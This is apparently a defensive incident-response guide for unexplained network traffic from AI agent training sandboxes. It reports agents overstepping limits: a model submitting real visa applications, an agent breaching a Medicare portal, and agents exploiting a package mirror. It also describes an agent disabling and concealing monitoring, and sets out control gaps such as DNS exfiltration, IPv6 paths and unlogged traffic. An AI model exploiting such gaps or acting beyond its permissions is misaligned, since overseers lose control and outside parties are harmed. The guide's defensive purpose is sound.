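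| From the second hour: intrusion | Look for logins, key use or software that the run does not explain | Security |
| From the second hour: agent | Find the episodes active at the time and read their tool calls | Run owner, with a security analyst |
| Every two hours | Put the findings on one timeline, and decide whether to escalate or notify | Incident lead |

Escalating means waking an executive who can stop all use of the model, bringing in outside investigators and preparing to notify others. The incident lead should escalate if any one of the following is true:

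- The traffic reached a system that the developer does not own.
- Somebody or something used one of the workload's credentials from another place.
- A firewall rule, monitor or log changed and nobody can say why.
- The same activity appears in a second run, or returns after the block.
- Four hours have passed and the team still cannot name the process that opened the connection.

The last condition keeps responders from gradually, without noticing, coming to treat an unexplained event as harmless. Finding a configuration error should not by itself lower the level of response, because the error doesn't show who or what sent the traffic.

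### What the government guidance adds

The October guidance contains ten practices in five stages. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which Johnson says is now the US government's preferred name for AI.

They build explicitly on *SP 800-61 Revision 3*, NIST's 2025 general guidance on cybersecurity incidents. It follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used catalogue of security tasks. The table matches the practices to those functions.

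| Stage | Practices for agent incidents | Nearest functions in the general guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff. | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Checking and securing the monitors. | Detect |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity. | Respond |
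| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume. | Recover |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying government. 10. Sharing information publicly. | Communication tasks within Respond and Recover |

The documents differ most in what they treat as an incident. The general guidance uses a definition from US law that covers anything that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, as well as violations of security policy. NIST, NSA and CISA add the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. They describe an AI system as the source of a control incident, and a system or information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server.

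"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies say that an adversary's prompt injection should not count as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent was following instructions. This differs from the May guidance, which lists prompt injection among behaviour risks. An agent exploiting a human configuration mistake on its own initiative does count as a control incident. NSA (2026), in its press release on the guidance, lists unsanctioned network activity first among its examples of control incidents. But a firewall alert can't show whether anybody instructed the activity, so a responder may not yet know which label applies, even when a strange connection certainly came from the agent.

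The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An open outbound path that no agent is known to have used could qualify. Under the general guidance, an engineer might correct the rule and close the ticket. Treating the path as a near-miss gives the team a reason to check old episodes for signs that an agent had already found it.

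Recovery also differs. After an ordinary intrusion, responders mainly need to restore clean systems and return them to service. A system restored after a control incident will run the agent again, so the agencies call for stronger containment before it resumes operation. They also tell developers to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

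The May guidance is for a wider audience, including ordinary businesses that deploy agents, but parts of it suit a training cluster. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing response procedures for a compromised agent, restricting permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions such as network egress. It is impractical for a person to approve each connection from thousands of sandboxes that last minutes, but a person can approve each new destination.

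None of this is settled practice. Raunak and Cihon's slides for a NIST workshop in May (2026) cite the White House's instruction to include AI in incident-response standards. NIST's November bulletin on the workshop listed updating SP 800-61, its incident-response guide, as future work. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh writes in *Thought for the week* (2026) that few organisations have adapted their crisis plans to AI incidents.

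### How the label changes legal duties

Whether a data breach law applies depends mostly on whose data somebody obtained. California requires a business to notify residents when an unauthorized person has, or probably has, acquired their unencrypted personal information, and since January 2026 the deadline has generally been 30 days. European law also covers accidental disclosure, and it gives organizations 72 hours to tell the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under either law, a developer that has lost personal data gains little by proving that the cause was a configuration error rather than an intrusion.

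If an agent breaks into somebody else's system, the organisation responsible for the data normally has the duty to notify individuals. It can't do that if it doesn't know about the break-in, so it depends on the developer to tell it.

State laws on advanced AI depend much more on the cause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute includes these four kinds of incident:

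- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for disasters on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

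Most unexplained traffic would meet none of these tests. The deception test is the most likely to matter on a training cluster, and it depends on what the model did. The test would not apply if a person disabled the monitoring, but the developer may have to report if the agent disabled it and concealed having done so. Saving the transcripts is therefore a legal precaution as well as a technical one. These laws also leave a gap, because an agent could enter an outside company's server, read business documents and injure nobody without creating a duty to report under SB 53 or to notify under a personal-data law.

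New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) says the law applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Some investigations take weeks, so a developer should prepare a preliminary report while the cause is still unknown and correct the report later.

The White House's AI task force has also said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, though it is not clear that this demand has the force of law. The statement followed an episode described in Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An Anthropic model in testing was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete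 visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. In October, the task force assigned an official to design a reporting process.

### Telling affected parties before the cause is known

An affected organisation needs to know what reached its systems, and can act on that without knowing the cause. The first notice should give the times of the connections with their time zone, the addresses they came from, the systems they reached and any accounts or keys involved. It should also list what the developer has blocked and give the time of the next update. The notice needs only one sentence on the cause, stating that the developer has not yet established whether a person, a program or an AI agent was responsible.

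The notice should ask the recipient to preserve its own logs before they expire, because they may be the only evidence of what the visitor read or changed. Developers should not write that there is "no evidence" of access to data unless somebody has looked for evidence, or call an event a harmless test just because a test was running at the time. The recipient should treat the event as an intrusion until it knows otherwise.

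Sometimes the victim will notice the activity first. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to create a channel for reports from affected third parties, and whoever reads those reports needs to be able to contact the incident lead directly. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the agencies' guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance is voluntary, so victims cannot rely on being notified.

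A victim can go months without knowing about a breach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

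For at least two months, OpenAI gave the portal's operators no warning that would have prompted them to save their logs, replace exposed credentials or check what the agent had seen. Australia's privacy law normally gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected data breach, and the delay was at least twice that long. Either slow detection or slow disclosure can cause such a delay. If a developer doesn't know what its agents reached, it needs better monitoring and a search of old transcripts. If it does know, it should send the notice without waiting for a full explanation.

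## How can a configuration error be confirmed or ruled out?

To confirm or rule out a configuration error, engineers have to find out whether ordinary software sent the traffic and whether the network was supposed to allow it. Checking the software first is better because it is quick and often resolves most of the alerts.

### Harmless traffic that looks hostile

A large cluster produces plenty of legitimate traffic that resembles an attack to anyone who sees only addresses, ports and volumes.

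| Source | Why it can trigger an alert | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Package managers | Thousands of sandboxes download from one unfamiliar address within minutes | The tasks list the same packages, and the mirror's log shows the requests |
| Experiment loggers, which send training measurements to a dashboard | Small, regular uploads resemble malware reporting to its operator | The address belongs to the dashboard's provider, and the uploads stop when the run stops |
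| Dataset and checkpoint transfers | A large upload resembles theft | The trainer's log records a save of that size, at that time, to that storage account |
| Time lookups | Every machine contacts the same outside server on a schedule | The machine image's settings name that server |
| Name lookups (DNS), which turn names into network addresses | Cloud services use long, random-looking names, and so do people who hide data in lookups | The names belong to services that the workload uses |
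| Health checks | One machine contacts all the others on the same ports, as a port scan would | The source is the cluster manager, and the ports match its settings |

A checkpoint of a model the size of ROME takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving a checkpoint and stealing one produce similar traffic on a network graph, so the destination of the transfer is more useful than its volume for telling them apart.

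Shared and reassigned addresses also cause false alarms. Many unrelated websites can share one address at a hosting company, and cloud providers reassign addresses that customers give up. A harmless service can therefore end up on a list of malicious addresses because of another site at the same address or a customer who used it earlier.

Some shared services have both legitimate and criminal users. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper about an AI assistant for security analysts, reproduces a July 2026 ticket about an internal machine that had connected to Cloudflare's tunnel service. At least one hacking group uses the service to control malware, but the analysts could not tell from the traffic whether this connection was malicious, so they asked the machine's owner. On a training cluster, the owner may not know either, because an agent could have opened the tunnel.

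### Subtracting the expected destinations

An inventory of expected destinations lets engineers remove the harmless alerts without arguing about each one. Every entry should record:

- the destination's name, address range and port
- which component may contact it, and at what stage of a task
- the direction and usual volume of the traffic
- the reason for it, the engineer responsible and a date for review

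Most entries come from settings files, sandbox network requests and the images. A week of recorded traffic will reveal forgotten ones, but a person should approve each addition, because a leak that started months ago will look normal in that recording.

An alert should come off the list only if it matches every part of the entry. A sandbox downloading from a package registry may match, while a GPU server uploading to the same registry does not. Engineers should also check which domain name the sandbox looked up at the time of the alert, since the IP address may belong to a different service today. They should save the alerts they remove, because an intruder or agent can misuse an approved destination.

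The inventory can only explain traffic that was recorded. According to AWS's *Flow log limitations*, the flow logs on Amazon's cloud leave out traffic to Amazon's own DNS server, its time service and the metadata service, which gives a virtual machine its settings and temporary credentials. They can also skip records when the logging system is short of capacity.

The missing lookups matter most because they can carry data out. A program can put stolen text into a name under a domain the thief owns, then look up that name. The cloud's DNS server passes the lookup to the thief's server, even if the sandbox has no other connection to the internet. To detect these lookups, engineers need the DNS server's query log, which they may have to switch on beforehand.

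### What changed, and who changed it

For the alerts that remain, engineers should compare the settings in force at the time of the alert with the last version that passed an egress test, since a version that ran without complaints may have had the same gap. They need to compare the live settings as well as the files in the code repository, because someone may have changed a rule by hand.

The comparison should include software versions. A comparison of labels alone would not have explained why Amazon's six containers could reach the internet.

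The next step is to search the audit logs for new routes, gateways and links between networks, for edited firewall rules, and for deleted cluster policies. Label changes also matter because labels determine which containers a Kubernetes policy covers, so removing one can lift a restriction without any change to the policy.

The search for changes should go back weeks. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so the most recent edit may not be the cause. A change made after the first alert can't explain that alert. If a known engineer made an earlier change for a documented reason, an error is likely. If nobody recognises the account that made the change, or the account's owner denies making it, the security team should treat it as possible evidence of an intrusion.

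Sometimes a provider's default leaves a network path open without anyone changing the configuration. According to Microsoft, its Azure cloud gives a virtual machine a public outbound address if nobody has configured another outbound method. Some machines have this address even when they send their traffic through a gateway or firewall, and they start using it if someone removes either one. An engineer who deletes a gateway to cut off a subnet could therefore open a direct route to the internet.

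Azure has since made new networks private by default. The change starts with a version of Azure's programming interface released after March 31, 2026, according to a post on Microsoft's community site (aimeelittleton, 2026). Older networks may still have the hidden address, and old deployment scripts may still create networks that have it.

### Working out the rules in force

Traffic leaving a sandbox may have to pass a cluster policy, a security group (the cloud firewall attached to a virtual machine), a subnet filter and a central firewall. A path is open only if a route exists and every control along it allows the connection. But a sandbox usually has several possible paths, including proxies, mirrors and links to other networks, and traffic can get out if any one of them is open. Engineers should list the paths before they check the rules on each.

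Systems also combine rules differently. Google Cloud applies the matching rule with the highest priority, even if a more specific rule contradicts it. Kubernetes doesn't rank rules and instead adds all their permissions together.

In Kubernetes, an object called a NetworkPolicy lists the connections that a pod (one or more containers sharing an address) may make. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, the policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plug-in enforces it. ADMIN Magazine's *Kubernetes networking in the kernel* names Flannel as a plug-in that does not. A cluster using such a plug-in still accepts the policy, so an engineer who only reads the settings will think unlisted connections are blocked.

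Even with a suitable plug-in, a policy can do less than its author intended:

- Pods can open any outbound connection by default. A policy with no outbound rules restricts only incoming traffic, unless it explicitly says that it applies to egress.
- One forgotten policy that allows all egress defeats every stricter policy for the same pod.
- Most plug-ins ignore these policies for pods that use the host machine's own network.
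- A pod that starts before the plug-in has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while.
- A policy that blocks everything is certain to block only three common protocols (TCP, UDP and SCTP). Whether it also stops a ping depends on the plug-in.

A managed cluster may still have these gaps. Google Cloud's *Automatically created firewall rules* explains that Google's managed Kubernetes service creates firewall rules only for incoming traffic and relies on the network to allow outgoing traffic by default.

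Cloud providers offer tools that do part of the calculation. On Azure, engineers can see all the rules that apply to a network interface and compare them with the intended ones, as Microsoft's *Effective security rules overview* suggests. Microsoft's *Verify effective network security rules with Network Watcher* recommends a companion tool, IP flow verify, which tests one connection and names the rule that allows or blocks it.

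On Amazon's cloud, Network Access Analyzer has a built-in search for outbound paths from machines to internet gateways. Reachability Analyzer examines the path between two chosen points and identifies what blocks it. Since May 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025), engineers have been able to exclude the firewall from that analysis to find any path that bypasses the firewall.

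These two tools analyze the settings without sending traffic, so they can miss a fault in the software that enforces the rules. According to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*, Reachability Analyzer does not support firewall rules based on lists of domain names, which many developers use to approve destinations. Network Access Analyzer ignores all firewall rules, according to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), so it may report a path that the firewall blocks. It also returns a representative set of paths, which may be incomplete.

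### Paths that engineers often miss

IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, runs alongside the older IPv4 on many networks. A Google Cloud firewall rule can cover IPv4 or IPv6 addresses but not both, so a rule that blocks every IPv4 destination does not affect IPv6 traffic. Both of Amazon's analysis tools examine only IPv4, so a clean report from either one is no evidence that the IPv6 path is closed.

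Name lookups often bypass the firewall as well as the flow log. AWS's *Security group rules* states that security groups cannot block lookups to Amazon's DNS server, and that developers need a separate DNS firewall to filter them. Google Cloud lets every virtual machine reach its metadata server, which also answers name lookups, regardless of firewall rules. In Kubernetes, a policy that denies all egress also blocks lookups, but an engineer who adds an exception to restore them may reopen this path without thinking of it as internet access.

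A private link connects two networks without crossing the public internet, but the network at the other end may have its own internet connection. The link can therefore be less safe than it looks on a diagram. Network Access Analyzer does not report paths into other accounts or regions, so engineers have to run it in each account and combine the results themselves.

Engineers should check permitted services that have their own internet access, such as the package mirror that OpenAI's agents exploited, just as closely. They should find out what each service can reach, what requests it accepts from a sandbox, and whether a sandbox can change its settings.

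### Probing from an empty sandbox

After calculating what the network rules should allow, engineers test what actually happens by starting an identical sandbox with no model running and sending test traffic from it.

Engineers should create the test container through the same system that starts real episodes, using the same image, labels, type of machine and software versions. A container started by hand may lack the label or setting that caused the problem. The test should also use the network rules from the time of the alert, because the emergency block would otherwise stop every probe. Engineers can recreate those rules in a separate network with no valuable credentials.

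The test then has four steps:

1. Leave the sandbox idle for longer than the usual gap between alerts, and record its traffic from the host.
2. Run the ordinary parts of the task without a model, including set-up scripts, package installation and the test suite.
3. Send probes to a server that the developer owns outside the cluster. Try IPv4 and IPv6, several ports, and both names and numeric addresses. Look up a unique name in a domain the developer controls, and try each proxy, mirror and private link.
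4. Compare the sandbox's results with the outside server's logs.

The outside logs are necessary because a timeout in the sandbox does not prove that the firewall blocked the probe. The probe may have reached the server and only the reply was lost, in which case the sandbox can still send data out. If a probe to an approved destination also fails, the sandbox's network may be broken. A probe to the outside server from a machine known to have internet access can confirm that the server is working.

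Engineers should repeat the test on several hosts, starting probes as soon as each sandbox launches and again a few minutes later. A sandbox that can connect only in its first seconds probably started before its policy took effect.

| Traffic without the probes | Result of the probes | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the alert | They get out | Something in the image or task set-up sends the traffic, so the model is not needed to explain it |
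| Same as in the alert | Blocked | Software keeps trying to connect, and the firewall refuses |
| None | They get out | The path is open, but the actor is still unknown |
| None | Blocked | The actor forced a path, the settings were different at the time, or the probes missed a path |

If the empty sandbox produces traffic that matches the alert in destination, port, timing and volume, engineers should identify the process responsible and the file it came from. The traffic can then be explained without the model, but an intruder may still be involved, because a malicious package in the image would also run in the empty sandbox. If sandboxes share a cache or mirror, engineers should repeat the test with a clean copy, because an agent in an earlier episode could have left the program that produced the traffic there.

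Failure to reproduce the traffic is weaker evidence, especially if the event is rare. Suppose a harmless background program causes the traffic in one episode out of 100. There would be an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) that 20 empty sandboxes would show no such traffic. Engineers would need about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. They can use fewer if they run the exact images and tasks from the affected episodes.

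When the probes contradict the calculation, the probes are better evidence about whether the path is open, but the disagreement still needs an explanation. Kubernetes (2021) describes a testing tool that sends traffic between pods and compares the results with the written policy. The tool found a bug that made one plug-in keep blocking traffic after engineers had deleted every policy. Reading the settings would not reveal that bug, or one that wrongly allowed traffic.

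A delay can also make configuration analysis and live probes disagree. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Connectivity Tests* says that Google's analysis tool takes 20 to 120 seconds to reflect a changed setting, or up to 15 minutes for its managed Kubernetes service. Live probes usually reflect the change at once. After a repair, engineers should test with new connections, because existing ones can stay open after a rule change.

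Google's tool can send live probes, but for internet destinations it tests only as far as the edge of Google's network, according to Google Cloud's *Connectivity Tests overview*. The tool reports a path as partially reachable if some probes arrive but fewer than 95 percent do. For an egress check, even one probe reaching a forbidden destination is a failure.

### When a vendor runs part of the environment

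When an outside company supplies the test machines and the developer supplies the model, each may assume the other has blocked internet access. Anthropic's models reached real systems after a misunderstanding of this kind with its evaluation partner, and Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Neither the developer nor the vendor can calculate the whole path alone. Google's tool has no data on networks outside Google Cloud, and Amazon's tools cover only what is visible to the customer's accounts. The developer and vendor should therefore keep a shared list of every path, recording who is responsible for closing it and the date and result of the last probe. An entry such as "The sandbox has no internet access" is too vague, because it may mean only that the sandbox has no direct route.

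The developer then needs to send probes from wherever the agent's commands run, and the vendor needs to send them from every machine the agent is supposed to reach or attack. An agent that takes over a practice target can use that machine's connections, so blocking the sandbox's outside access is not enough if the target still has it.

Probing also helps after an incident, when a developer has to decide which old runs to review. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. It later found that the search had missed some transcripts from runs with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Recorded probe results for each environment would be a better basis for choosing which transcripts to search than people's beliefs about which environments had internet access.

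### A worked example

In this invented case, a developer trains a coding agent in virtual machines on Google Cloud. Overnight, the security system raises 1,200 alerts about the sandbox network.

The engineers first check the alerts against the inventory. They trace 1,010 to health checks from a new cluster manager and 140 to uploads to the experiment logger, whose provider has moved to new addresses. The provider confirms the move, and the logger's records match the uploads. The remaining 50 are for IPv6 connections to an unfamiliar storage company.

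The sandbox firewall rules match the last known good version, but the audit log shows that nine days earlier an engineer enabled IPv6 on the network for another project. The rule that blocks outbound traffic covers only IPv4, so Google's default rule still allows outbound IPv6 traffic. An analysis of the path to an IPv4 address correctly reports it as blocked, but that result is irrelevant to these alerts.

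Next, the engineers recreate the settings and start empty sandboxes. Probes fail over IPv4 but reach the developer's outside server over IPv6. When idle, the sandboxes send nothing. When the engineers run the affected tasks' test suites, one suite downloads a sample file from the storage company, and its downloads match 46 of the 50 alerts in timing, size and destination.

The other four connections went to the same company, but each uploaded two megabytes, and nothing in the tasks or test suites uploads anything. The engineers have confirmed a configuration error and traced 46 connections to a harmless sender. They close the IPv6 path and pass the other four connections to the colleagues investigating outside intrusion and the agent's actions.

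### The test to run before every new workload

Most of this work is easier to do before a run than during an incident. A workload counts as new if it has a different image, set of tasks, vendor, network permission or version of the cluster software.

1. Write down the workload's expected destinations, including what its mirrors and proxies may reach.
2. Start empty sandboxes through the normal launch system.
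3. Probe the approved destinations, which should answer, and a range of forbidden ones, which should not. Include IPv6, name lookups, private links and the vendor's machines.
4. Check that the forbidden probes triggered alerts, since a firewall that blocks silently will not warn anyone about an agent's attempts.
5. Prevent the run from starting if any result is wrong, and require a named person to approve an exception.
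6. Save the results with the exact settings, so that they become the last known good version.

The launch system can do all of this automatically, and it should repeat the probes during long runs because other teams will keep changing the network. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

Simple probes find paths that are already open, but not ones an agent could open by exploiting a flaw in a shared service. OpenAI is therefore also developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments and look for such flaws. Developers whose agents can find new vulnerabilities need to run this kind of test too, including on the package mirror.

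## How can an outside intrusion be confirmed or ruled out?

An outside intrusion is easier to confirm than to rule out. A single login that nobody at the company can explain may be enough to confirm one, but ruling one out means searching logs that the developer may not have kept. Even after confirming an intrusion, investigators still need evidence that the intruder controlled the machine that opened the unexpected connection when it did, because a large cluster can have an intruder and a misbehaving agent at the same time.

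### How outsiders have got in

Most known attacks on machine-learning systems started with a management service left open to the internet, a poisoned software package or a stolen key.

Ray is the best-documented example of an open service. It accepts jobs through a web interface that often requires no password, so anyone who can reach the interface can run code on the cluster. Ray's developers don't regard this as a flaw, because they intend Ray only for trusted networks. In March 2024, the security company Oligo revealed that attackers were exploiting exposed Ray clusters, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. According to HITB's *Thousands of servers hacked in ongoing attack targeting Ray AI framework*, the attacks had been going on for at least seven months. The intruders had tampered with models, stolen access tokens, and installed cryptocurrency miners and reverse shells.

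*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, run by a different group. By then, Oligo's scans found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand, though some were decoys meant to attract attackers. The intruders first submitted a job that made the server contact an address they were watching, which confirmed that the server would run their commands. They then used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in the cluster. Oligo noticed the campaign in November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024.

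The same route still worked in late October 2026. The Hacker News reports that in the SANSAR mining case, the intruder's jobs on an exposed Ray component listed the cluster's GPUs, sent the list to an outside server and then opened a reverse shell. Gund and Maniath's report for Microsoft (2026) covers intrusions into three other AI services with similar weaknesses, including LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to language models.

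Malicious packages let an attacker in without any open port. In December 2024, someone published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) identified the cryptocurrency miner inside them as XMRig, a freely available program. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traced the first two versions to the project's automated build system and the other two to an old publishing token that nobody had revoked.

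Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) gives exact times for the attack. For example, the first malicious version was available from 20:51 UTC on December 4 until 09:15 the next morning. Investigators can use these times to decide which sandbox images to check. But a package mirror may keep serving its own copy after PyPI removes the original, so the mirror's download log is a better guide than the public dates.

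The main poisoned packages of 2026 stole credentials. On March 24, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM's Python package. The package had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. The malware could also spread through Kubernetes clusters and install backdoors. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner. In April, two releases of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, contained what appeared to be a credential stealer, according to OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026). In firewall logs, such a theft may appear as one small upload during installation, and someone may use the stolen keys much later from another place.

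An intruder with a stolen key may not need to access the cluster. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025, in which intruders used customers' keys to rent machines in the customers' names and had miners running within 10 minutes. They created 14 groups of virtual machines, each of which could grow to 999 machines, and requested GPUs for some of the groups.

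Alibaba Cloud has a history of mining attacks. In the early 2020s, Trend Micro found that several groups' malware disabled or removed the security program that Alibaba installs on its virtual machines. Nothing links these groups to the ROME incident, but the past attacks help explain why an outside compromise was one of the researchers' first suspicions.

### Activity where no agent was running

An agent's commands run only during its episodes, so traffic at other times or from other machines points away from it. To check this, investigators compare the flow log with two other records: the scheduler's list of which jobs ran on which machines, and the training software's start and end times for each episode. Three findings favour an outsider:

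- The traffic began before the first episode.
- It continued after the last sandbox had gone.
- It came from a machine that never hosted a sandbox.

Each of these signs can have a harmless explanation. Machines download images before a run and upload logs after it. A wrong clock can make traffic seem to occur at an unusual time, and an out-of-date address list can make it seem to come from the wrong place. The inventory of expected destinations should account for most of the harmless traffic.

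An agent can also cause all three. It may leave a program running on a shared service, or take over a machine outside its sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did with the package mirror. Investigators therefore need to check every run that could have reached the machine, including runs that ended weeks earlier. If no sandbox could ever have reached the machine, the case for an outside intruder is much stronger.

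When engineers pause every sandbox on a machine as part of the emergency response, they can also test where the traffic comes from, because nothing inside a paused sandbox can send any. If the firewall continues to block new connection attempts from that machine, something outside the sandboxes is making them. It could be an intruder's program, but it could also be a harmless one or one that an agent planted.

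Network traffic that coincides with training episodes doesn't rule out an outside intrusion, because a poisoned package can produce the same pattern. It could have done so in the ROME case.

### Logins, keys and open ports

The cloud audit log records the address each request came from. In the mining campaign that AWS describes, the intruders used stolen keys from an unfamiliar network and location. They also checked how many machines they could start and made "dry run" requests, which test a permission without using it. Developers who never make dry runs can treat one as an early warning.

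An unfamiliar address may belong to an engineer who is travelling or to a new automated tool. The quickest check is to call the owner of the key that was used. If the owner denies making the request, the next step is to check whether any sandbox could have read the key, because an agent with internet access could have sent the request through an outside relay. If no agent could have reached the key and nobody recognises the address, that is some of the best evidence of an outsider that investigators are likely to find.

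A familiar address does not rule out an intrusion, because the intruder may be working from a machine on the cluster. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who changed address with every request and used 19 identities. Searching for one suspicious address would have found little of this activity. Starting with one suspicious identity is better, using the audit log to find every key it created and every role it took on.

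An open management port shows how someone could have entered but not that anyone did. The firewall settings show that the port was open, the flow log shows which addresses connected, and the service's own log may show what each connection was used for. Ray keeps a job history, where Lumelsky and Elbaz could read the attackers' reverse-shell commands on the hijacked clusters. But an agent could also submit a job if its sandbox can reach Ray's interface, so investigators should match the time of the job to the flow log to see whether the request came from outside the cluster or from a sandbox.

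Sometimes these records are missing. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a LiteLLM server on Amazon's cloud that was mining cryptocurrency, which the security company Darktrace investigated in June 2026. The server's SSH port was open to the entire internet, and outside addresses had made many short connections to it, which suggested that someone was guessing passwords. The server then downloaded 3.42 megabytes from an address that appeared to host a miner. Minutes later it contacted a mining pool, a service that combines the work of many miners and divides the earnings among them.

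Darktrace had no logs from the server itself, so it could not confirm that any login had succeeded or how the miner had started. The next day, someone used one of the customer's keys from an address in Vietnam and tried to create a new account, but Darktrace could not show that the two events were connected. An intruder was still by far the most likely explanation, partly because mining is not part of a gateway's normal work. On a machine full of agent sandboxes, the same network records would not have settled whether an intruder was responsible.

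Process records can help confirm an intrusion. In the LiteLLM intrusion that Microsoft investigated, they showed the gateway program starting a command shell and Python. A gateway should almost never do that, so such a record is strong evidence of an intrusion. An agent's sandbox starts shells and Python constantly, so the same record there is not useful evidence.

### Mining, malware and persistence

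Mining traffic alone is weak evidence of who started the miner. XMRig or a close variant turned up in the Ultralytics packages, on hijacked Ray clusters and in Microsoft's LiteLLM case. The Ray attackers downloaded at least one copy from XMRig's official page. An agent could download the same file and connect to the same pool, so neither the file's fingerprint nor the pool's address would show who was responsible.

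The traffic can also be hard to recognise. The Ray attackers encrypted it and sent it to port 443, as ordinary web browsing does. A flow log would show only a long connection to an unfamiliar address, and investigators would need the DNS query log or a list of running processes to identify the address as a mining pool.

The wallet that receives the money is more useful. Some pools publish each wallet's earnings, so investigators can check whether it was collecting money from other machines before the training run began. If so, it probably belongs to a criminal. Lumelsky and Elbaz published the wallet addresses from their case, and a match with one of them would be strong evidence that the attackers' software was running, but would not show how it got there.

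Some behaviour makes sense only for someone mining cryptocurrency for profit. The Ray attackers killed rival miners' processes, blocked their mining pools and limited their own software to about 60 percent of a cluster's processors so that the owners would be slower to notice. A model training on programming tasks has no obvious reason to do any of this, though it could run a script that does.

Malware may also falsify the evidence on the machine it infects. The modified library in the SANSAR case reported GPU use of zero, with random but believable temperatures of 36 to 46 degrees Celsius and power readings of 100 to 200 watts. According to The Hacker News, the intruders also installed a rootkit, which is malware that changes the operating system, to hide processes, files and network connections. It could load again whenever the machine restarted. Investigators should therefore compare the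 machine's own readings with measurements the malware can't alter, such as the cloud's flow log, the power meter on the rack or a copy of memory made from outside a virtual machine.

Intruders usually try to make sure they can return. The Ray attackers added their own SSH keys and a scheduled job that downloaded their script again every 15 minutes. The attackers in the AWS campaign created a new cloud account and switched on a setting that prevents the deletion of virtual machines, which can defeat automatic clean-up. A disk snapshot will usually show scheduled jobs and added SSH keys, while the audit log shows new accounts and changed settings.

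Administrators' tools often create scheduled jobs and accounts, so the first check is whether one of these tools created the job or account in question. Agents may also create scheduled jobs, for example to keep a test server running, so a job inside a sandbox is weak evidence of an intrusion. A new SSH key on the host machine or a new cloud account is much stronger evidence if no agent had the access needed to create it.

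### Attackers who use agents

Investigators can no longer use speed to tell a developer's agent from an outsider, because outsiders also use agents. The intruder that Brucato and Clark studied went from stolen keys to full administrative control in eight minutes, apparently with a language model's help. In a December 2026 attack on an internet provider, linked to a tool called CyberStrikeAI, the intruder planted remote-control scripts on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

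Scale is no better as a test. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations with AI workflows in which a person approved the steps. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google found attackers using a system that compares web applications before and after a security patch, works out what the patch fixed, then writes and launches an attack, all without human input.

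The style of an attack can mislead investigators too. Brucato and Clark's intruder named one login session "claude-session" and tried to enter cloud accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012. A script from the same attack referred to an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist. These clues suggest that a language model was involved, but they don't show whose model it was or who was directing it. A responder at an AI company might blame the company's own agent. Microsoft also noticed tidy, well-commented code that an AI system could have written, but declined to conclude who wrote it.

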